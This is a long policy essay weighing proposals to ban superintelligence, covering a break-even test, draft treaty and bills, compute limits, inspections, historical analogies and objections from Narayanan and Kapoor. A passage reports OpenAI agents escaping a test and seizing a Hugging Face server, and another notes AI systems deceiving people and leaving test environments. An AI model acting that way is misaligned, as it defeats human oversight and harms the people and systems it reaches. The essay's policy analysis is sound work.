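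Regulators also don't require perfect safety. They approve toxic chemotherapy drugs because cancer is worse. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Hardin quotes Bengio as saying that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No medicine could meet that standard, and a ban that required it would probably never end. A maximum acceptable probability of disaster, like those nuclear regulators use, would be easier to defend, but applying it would require calculating the probability, which nobody can do for superintelligence.

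### A break-even test

The missing premise, that a ban would do more good than harm, can be written as an inequality. A ban is worth it when

q(p0 − p1) > T·c + h

- p0 is the risk without a ban.
- p1 is the risk that remains after a successful delay.
- q is the chance that the ban holds.
- T is the length of the ban in years.
- c is the cost of each year of delay.
- h is the harm that the ban itself does.

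Every term except q and T is in percentage points of the value at stake, meaning everything people would lose in the worst outcome. A p0 of 10 is a 10% chance of losing all of it. If c is 0.1, a year of delay is as bad as a 0.1% chance of losing everything. The losses from delay would include the deaths of people waiting for a cure that AI would have found sooner. The harm h could include abuses of the new surveillance powers or a conflict over enforcement.

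The left side is the expected gain. The risk falls from p0 to p1 if the ban holds and stays at p0 if it fails, so the average reduction is q(p0 − p1).

The three cases below are illustrations, not estimates. In each, the ban lasts ten years, each year of delay does 0.1 units of harm, and the ban does 1 further unit of harm overall, so the total harm is 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.

| Illustration | p0 | p1 | q | Gain | Cost | Worth it? |
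|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, fairly reliable ban | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Low risk, fairly reliable ban | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | No |
| High risk, unreliable ban | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | No |

At the higher risk, the ban is worth it if its chance of holding is above one in three. At the lower risk, even a ban certain to hold would gain 0.6 points and lose 2. Two people can therefore reject the same ban for unrelated reasons. One thinks the danger is small, and the other agrees with Hinton about the danger but doesn't believe governments could enforce the ban. Evidence that the danger is large could change the first person's mind but not the second's, because the second already believes it.

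The length of the ban matters too. In the first illustration, a ban longer than 20 years isn't worth it unless the extra time lowers p1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay of about 14 years would raise the loss to 2.4, still less than the gain of 3. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. A 30-year ban would bring a loss of 4, so it would need a two-in-three chance of holding, unless researchers used the time to bring p1 below 4.

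Some of the test's simplifications count against a ban, and another favours it. All ten years of delay count as a loss even if the ban collapses early. If a failed ban in the third illustration lasted only two years, the expected loss would drop from 2 to 1.36, which is still more than the gain of 1.2. The test also leaves out the extra years that people would live if a ban merely postponed a catastrophe, which would count in the ban's favour. On the other hand, the risk stays the same in the test if a ban fails, although a ban that drove AI research into secret laboratories could increase it. Critics dispute every number in the test, but both they and the signatories need estimates of the same quantities.

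### What the law would forbid

A law that banned only a finished superintelligence would take effect too late, because the dangerous system would already exist. The drafters therefore also forbid steps towards it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill's terms.

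| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | British bill (ControlAI) | American bill (Sanders and Casar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the state's authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
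| Other restrictions | Large training runs; research into better algorithms and AI chips | Automated AI research; gains in skills such as hacking and manipulation | A pause on advanced AI development |
| Main enforcer | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | The Home Secretary | A new federal agency |
| Heaviest penalties | Sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a country's AI facilities | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
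| End of the ban | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | None given | None for superintelligence; the pause ends once the agency has rules in place |

The American definition is by far the broadest because it covers AI that merely matches people, and a court might decide that some of today's models already match people across a broad range of tasks. The British bill would make it a crime to have AI carry out AI research without a person approving each main stage. Under the bill, some of the work Anthropic already gives its models with only high-level supervision might be illegal if done in Britain.

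Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely pass, and that the American bill conflicts with the Republican congressional majority's agenda. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of other states. A British ban alone would hardly lower the risk, since most frontier AI companies are elsewhere, so its main value would be in getting other countries to follow.

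### Limits on computing power

The draft treaty relies on a number that inspectors can measure, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose three levels, counted in single arithmetic operations:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
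- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers have to hand over their code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The treaty's upper limit on the computing used to train a model is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the limit, and GPT-4 took more than ten times the limit in 2023. People could go on using existing models, but no company could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4. A treaty against superintelligence would in practice be a moratorium on new frontier AI, which is a much larger demand than many signers of the October 2025 statement may have had in mind.

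Chips are easier to control than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. The treaty would give countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a cheat using them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but Scher and colleagues admit that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

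Limits on chips would not work for long without limits on research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, because researchers find better training methods. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^24 operations to reach today would take 10^22 in just over four years, few enough that a developer would not need permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that if governments control only computing power, AI will keep improving through data and algorithms.

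The treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, so watching most of them is conceivable. It would also seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

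One assumption behind the treaty has become harder to defend. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, AI was doing a substantial part of the company's research with little supervision. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what people use existing models for, which is harder and more invasive. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and cited it as a reason to act early. A commentary in the online magazine Persuasion also argues for acting soon, on the grounds that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

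### Inspection and penalties

Inside the declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure the chips' power use and rerun some jobs to check that operators had described them truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so slow cables would prevent the training of new models but let existing services continue.

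A country that suspected a secret project elsewhere could ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the weakness by letting both powers use their own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

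Penalties would start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. If these failed, countries could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that were building superintelligence. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two leading figures at MIRI, accepts that military force may be necessary against a country determined to go ahead (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*). In the break-even test, h therefore has to include some chance of war. Countries may never have to carry out the threat if every government believes it, but a government that doubted it might risk going ahead.

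The treaty also rewards countries for joining. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares this kind of bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power. That deal has worked fairly well, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one failure would be too many with superintelligence, so their treaty is much stricter.

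### When a ban would end

Nobody would choose T directly, because a moratorium lasts until someone meets its conditions. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has two, a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The civil society groups that demanded a halt to frontier AI in September 2026 set five, in the text that Media Rights Agenda published:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms.
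- Companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability if they fail.
- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement.
- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

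The 2025 conditions depend on what scientists know and what the public wants, and a parliament cannot legislate a scientific consensus. Governments could meet most of the 2026 conditions by passing laws and paying inspectors. For example, a parliament can order companies to disclose their safety spending within a year. The civil society moratorium would stop far more AI at the start, but it could end sooner. Uncontrollable superintelligence would still be prohibited afterwards, because that prohibition is one of the moratorium's conditions.

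The 2025 statement is also vague about who decides. It doesn't define a broad consensus, and LeCun and Yampolskiy will probably never agree about AI, whatever the evidence. It doesn't specify which public's support would count either, although people in every country would share the risk. A company could announce that it had met both conditions, and no institution would have the authority to contradict it. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more specific. They suggest waiting until, among other things, researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and governments have set up a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, but they still leave the final decision to political leaders.

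A halt can end well when people know what safe work looks like. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced the halt with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments and still prohibited a few. They could do this in seven months because they understood how to contain bacteria. AI researchers don't yet have comparable rules for superintelligence and could hardly write them that quickly.

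Lawmakers can also set a condition that they alone control. In a Senate bill introduced in March, Sanders proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A draft released by his office quotes both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Such a condition is clear, but Congress could meet it with a weak law.

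### Human cloning

When scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many people expected someone to clone a human being soon. Nobody is known to have done it, although it is not banned everywhere. Britain and many other countries ban cloning to produce a baby, but the United States has no federal ban. The United Nations failed to negotiate a treaty because governments disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

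The prohibition on human cloning has held mainly because few people want to break it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a doctor who tried the same with people could expect miscarriages and sick infants. Infertile couples have better options. A country that cloned people would gain no money or power over its rivals, so no government felt it had to do it first.

Even so, one determined scientist can break such a norm. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The harm was limited to a few children, so his punishment was of some use as a warning to others, but punishment would be useless after humans lost control of an AI system.

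Another rule from the same field is Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which the Warnock committee proposed in 1984 and Parliament made law in 1990. *Superintelligent AI* (Clement-Jones, 2026) notes that Lord Hunt recommended the committee's approach in a House of Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026. The limit was clear and easy to check. It was also easy to obey, because until 2016 nobody could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. Once scientists could, some of them began to argue for a longer limit. This is a reason to agree on a ban before anyone can do what it forbids, and with superintelligence there may not be much time left.

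### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, yet after signing, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

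The treaty banning biological weapons didn't fail entirely. The United States had given up its programme in 1969 and destroyed its weapons, and today no government claims to have any. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them, which meant that many countries gave up little by renouncing them. Soviet leaders saw more value in the weapons, suspected that the Americans were cheating too, and could hide a weapons laboratory inside an ordinary vaccine or pesticide factory.

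Superintelligence is much closer to this case than to cloning, because it could bring enormous wealth and military power to whoever controlled it. Supporters of a ban answer that nobody would control it. The RUSI commentary argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. That would be a strong reason to comply, but only for leaders who believed it. Soviet officials broke the biological weapons treaty because they trusted themselves to handle anthrax, and a government that trusted its own AI researchers might reason the same way.

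Inspectors would have one advantage over inspectors looking for biological weapons, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is much harder to disguise than a laboratory. The nuclear powers that negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 banned the kinds of test they could reliably observe and left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. The AI treaty's limits on large data centres follow the same principle, but a few people with ordinary computers could break its ban on research unnoticed. The less computing power a dangerous system needs, the more a ban on superintelligence would depend on trust, as the ban on biological weapons does.

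## Objections that the risk is too uncertain for a ban

A ban would be expensive, and governments would have to pay for much of it before anyone knew how large the danger was. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers at Princeton, think this uncertainty rules out a ban. Unlike most of the critics, they accept that AI will keep getting more capable.

### Estimates without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction to a sceptic, and reject them all.

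Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the result would probably be very low, and would describe today's AI instead of the systems people fear.

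A tested theory can also support a risk estimate. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, know how the frequency falls as the size rises, and can work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%.

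Combining many judgements in a model doesn't remove the problem. Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes control in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 29%. The average is about 10%, but nearly all of it comes from the 29%, so a disagreement about the average is a disagreement about whether the worst case deserves a third of the weight.

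Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt estimates of extinction risk from forecasters with a good record, whom people often trust even when they can't explain their methods. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On one standard score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, and on another, about a trillion.

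Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect the exaggeration. An overall score hides it, but someone could check the 1% forecasts separately. Out of 500 such forecasts, about five of the events should happen if the forecasts are right, but almost certainly none would if the true chance were one in a million. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends keeping forecasting records because they show who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of milestones can be useful. But a good record on milestones is little evidence that a forecaster can judge whether people could resist a superhuman system, which is where the forecasters disagree most.

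The signatories can give up their probability estimates and keep their argument. Hinton came close to doing so when he told Jensen Huang that he wasn't predicting anything. Governments sometimes act on a danger that has no reference class. In 1969 NASA quarantined the first astronauts to walk on the Moon for three weeks, in case they had brought back microbes. Nobody could have calculated that risk, and NASA dropped the precaution after its third landing. But the quarantine required very little sacrifice, whereas a ban could require a great deal, so governments need at least a rough idea of the size of the danger before imposing one. In the illustrations of the break-even test, a fairly reliable ban was worth it at a 10% risk but not at 1%. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%, the test can't settle the matter for either side.

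Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". On this view, only those who want the restriction must justify their estimates. But the belief that a superintelligence would be safe is controversial too, and a company that acts on it exposes everyone else to the consequences. The principle is a much stronger defence of people who risk their own lives than of people who risk the lives of others. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so it needs a better method than the ones they reject.

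### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own theory of where AI is going in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products, and it predicts delays at each stage. Electric generators did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars, which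 improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. On this view, the economy will take decades to absorb AI even if the methods improve very fast.

The theory also offers an answer to Hinton. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely but deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have done well at less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would face "immediate shutdown and redesign" long before anyone let it run a factory.

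"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could find out. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. It argues that governments should likewise pay for better evidence before they impose drastic restrictions.

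A supporter of a ban can use the asteroid comparison to argue the opposite. Looking at an asteroid through a telescope doesn't bring it closer, whereas the most informative experiment on superintelligence would be to build it. A moratorium would give researchers time to study weaker systems first, and without one they may not have long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote on 19 November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not." The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* expects that policymakers will have to decide while the evidence is still uncertain.

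### How the theory did in 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that there were limits on how fast even AI methods could advance. They wrote that researchers crowd around popular ideas, and that it is harder for new ideas to break through in a field that publishes more papers. They acknowledged that AI might one day improve itself without limit, but thought automation was more likely to increase gradually.

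They now put less weight on those limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a new research organisation and wrote that they expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had the best AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

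Ten days later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta took the proof as the clearest sign that superintelligence was coming, and argued that the hardest part of building it was probably over.

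The proof is weaker evidence for that than Wang thought. Mathematics is comparatively easy for AI, because a computer can check a proof line by line and a model can practise on millions of problems. Success there doesn't show that AI could run a ministry or win a war. But it does count against a 2025 prediction that there would be relatively few real tasks at which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess. Research mathematics may soon be one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a mathematician worked with the AI, and that they compare AI with people who use AI, not with people alone. That answer becomes less convincing as the person does less of the work.

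In software, the theory of slow adoption seems to hold for the economy but not for the AI companies. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no widespread job losses in American payrolls up to June 2026, as one would expect if adoption were slow. Anthropic, however, estimates that AI's share of its research work has grown very quickly. Adoption is exceptionally easy there because the staff built the tool and need no regulator's permission to use it. But an intelligence explosion would need only a few such companies, and hospitals and factories could lag 20 years behind without slowing it down.

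The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is the hardest case for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to give AI power step by step, as it earned their trust. OpenAI's agents took control of Hugging Face's server even though Hugging Face had never decided to trust them. OpenAI's staff then responded to the warning signs by repairing the damage and resuming the test, rather than immediately shutting the system down and redesigning it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same is true of an AI system that attacks without orders.

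They can fairly reply that people did stop the agents, and that stronger computer security works against escaped AI just as it works against criminals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls are enough for a system whose goals conflict with ours. The July agents were not nearly capable enough to settle that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour several new AI safety laws, such as protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb and repair harm, and they object to limits on who may build or use powerful AI. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, takes their theory further and concludes that new AI safety laws would be premature.

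They are stricter about what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure needs more justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on superintelligence clearly meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the other two. If a system escapes control, the company that built it is responsible, and a ban that a parliament debates and passes is normal lawmaking. Restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing AI need much more justification under this test, because most of the burden falls on companies and customers who have done nothing wrong.

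### Where superintelligence begins and a ban ends

The Sanders and Casar bill, under which an executive could go to prison for 20 years, could be challenged as too vague, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' own summary also includes AI that only matches people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

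Politicians have made the word vaguer still. In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to call frontier AI "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Someone who adopted that usage would think a ban on superintelligence covered the chatbot on their phone.

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks. The model outperforms every human on the 70 tasks whose answers a computer can check. It does 20 of the others about as well as a good professional and the remaining 10 badly. It shows no sign of being able to plan and carry out an attack on humanity.

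| Definition of superintelligence | The model's result | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks (superintelligence statement) | 70 of 100 | No |
| Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (press release for the statement) | 70 of 100 | Yes |
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar's summary) | 90 of 100 | Yes |
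| Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity (draft treaty by Scher and colleagues) | No sign of it | No |

The choice of tasks matters as much as the definition. If 96 of the 100 tasks had checkable answers, the same model would outperform everyone at 96 and arguably meet the strictest wording about tasks. With only 40 such tasks, it would outperform everyone at 40, too few to count as "most".

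Narayanan and Kapoor object to the concept of superintelligence itself, because they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. That seems too quick, because people gain little from a system they can't understand or one that works against them. The objection also doesn't apply to the draft treaty, which defines superintelligence by its power to destroy, not by its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that power is the property that matters.

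Lawmakers have replaced vague words with numbers before. British law long forbade driving while unfit through drink, and courts had to decide who had been unfit. In 1967 Parliament set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The limit is crude, since some people drive badly below it, but every driver can know it and the police can test for it. The treaty's limits on computing power serve the same purpose. But Parliament could draw on research that compared the blood of drivers who crashed with that of drivers who did not. Nobody can make a similar comparison between AI models that caused a catastrophe and those that didn't, so any limit on AI will be partly a guess.

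Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on several limits to how smart superintelligence gets, rather than one, with safeguards in place before each step up. Each step would still need a test, but setting a limit slightly too high would do less damage if another limit followed soon after. However, the agreement would be between laboratories, so a company under pressure could decide that it had passed the test.

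The superintelligence statement's conditions for ending a ban are harder to fix. Suppose 80% of the relevant scientists think a company's design is safe, 12% are unsure and 8% expect disaster. The company would call this a broad consensus, and its opponents would reply that nobody should fill a dam that 8% of its engineers expect to burst. "Strong public buy-in" is just as open to dispute, because the statement doesn't say which country's public counts.

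A statute could name a panel of scientists, set the majority it needs and have parliament vote on behalf of the public. That would settle who decides, but not what evidence they should require. Congress used a similarly vague standard in 1962 when it required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The regulator made that standard workable by generally asking for two good trials, which it could do because doctors already knew how to run a trial. Scientists don't yet know what experiment would show that a superintelligence is safe, and lawmakers can't fix that by drafting the statute better.

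### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Narayanan and Kapoor see the reasoning of Pascal's wager in parts of the AI safety movement. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a believer gives up. Similarly, some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so vast that almost any chance of it outweighs every other concern.

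Someone could claim that a new video game has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction. The expected loss is eight lives if we count only the eight billion people alive today, but ten million if we also count ten million billion future people, and banning the game then looks urgent. But someone else could claim that the ban itself has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, and nobody could tell which chance was larger. The objection applies to policies like this ban, where the chance of extinction is so small that no evidence shows whether the policy raises or lowers it.

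Signatories who put the risk at several per cent reject this criticism. Even without counting future generations, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, and a ban that cut the risk to 4% would save 80 million lives on average. People insure their houses against fires, which are much less likely.

This answer works only if the chance is several per cent, which brings back the complaint that nobody has a method for estimating it. But the signatories only have to show that the risk isn't tiny, and a confident claim that it is tiny needs evidence too. Suppose an expert argues that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the expert's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that the chance of such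 an error often dominates estimates of rare disasters.

Someone could use the same trick to inflate the risk of an alien invasion. But some of the early steps towards an AI disaster have already happened. AI systems have deceived people, broken rules and got out of test environments, whereas nobody has seen comparable signs of an alien invasion. This evidence doesn't establish a 5% risk, but it makes an estimate of one in a million very hard to defend.

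The objection can apply to a particular ban even if the risk is large, because the ban's benefit depends on how much it lowers that risk. A British ban on its own might lower it by one chance in a million, and small, unpredictable side effects could easily outweigh that benefit.

### Which objections could defeat a ban

The view of AI as a normal technology is the only objection that could defeat the case for every kind of ban. If organisations can reliably keep very capable AI from gaining power, a ban would remove little risk and delay large benefits. The events of 2026 made it harder to believe that AI companies can do this, but they didn't show that society as a whole can't.

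Without reliable probabilities, a figure such as 10% cannot prove that a ban is worthwhile, but this does not refute the broader case for one. The uncertainty is also a reason to prefer bans that would still be tolerable if the risk turned out to be low. A ban on superintelligence alone comes much closer to meeting that standard than a moratorium on all frontier AI, which would take new products away from people who use AI every day. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities rules out a ban only for someone who has good grounds to think that the risk, or the ban's effect on it, is tiny.

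A law that is vague about what it forbids needs better drafting, with a measurable limit and an agency that can revise it. Vagueness about when the ban ends is more serious, because it comes from what scientists don't know. Lawmakers could at least have the ban expire on a set date unless they voted to renew it, so that they would have to defend it again with whatever evidence had appeared since.

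## Objections that a ban would fail or do harm

Even a ban with a measurable limit and an expiry date could fail if people broke it, and it could do harm even if everyone obeyed. Some critics who raise these objections share many of the signatories' fears about AI.

### Why violations would get harder to detect

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on counting chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concedes that advances in AI "could hurt its efficacy". Such advances are already under way, as training keeps getting cheaper and anyone can download a strong model.

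Suppose someone violating a ban hides 100 chips, few enough that inspectors might well miss them. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the hidden site would be no easier to detect, but after two years it could do what takes 900 chips today. After four years it could do what takes 8,100, which is close to the size of site that intelligence agencies could probably find now.

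If the treaty's restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hidden site would need more than 11 years, instead of a little over four, to match 10,000 of today's chips. But research is much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.

Someone could evade the treaty by starting from a downloaded model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much computing to train as the treaty's upper limit allows, and anyone who already has a copy would only need to hide the further training, such as practice at hacking or AI research. The treaty could count the original computing toward the total, but a person breaking the law will not declare which model they started from. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign and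 dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart.

Limits on chips and data centres could still catch large projects, and a project's size affects how much it adds to the danger that signatories fear most. If the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run needed a million chips, a hidden site with 100 chips would support a few hundred, enough for a serious laboratory but a much slower route to an intelligence explosion. Chip limits could therefore probably prevent industrial-scale development for some years, though more and more small projects would get through. That would be acceptable to supporters of a short ban, but a halt lasting decades would need the research limits to work as well.

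### Would China continue?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the superintelligence statement with Max Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates in November 2025. Ball called it "a really big cost" for the United States to slow itself down while others do not (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the host's transcript). Beijing would have the same worry about a secret American project.

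A government could believe in the danger and still cheat on a ban, which weakens the usual reply that no government wants a machine it cannot control. Suppose a government values dominance through superintelligence at 20 points and would lose 100 points if it lost control. At a 10% chance of losing control, a secret project is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 points, so the government expects to gain by cheating. That expected gain disappears only when the chance reaches one in six. These values are invented, but they show that persuading leaders to accept Hinton's 10% might not be enough to make them comply.

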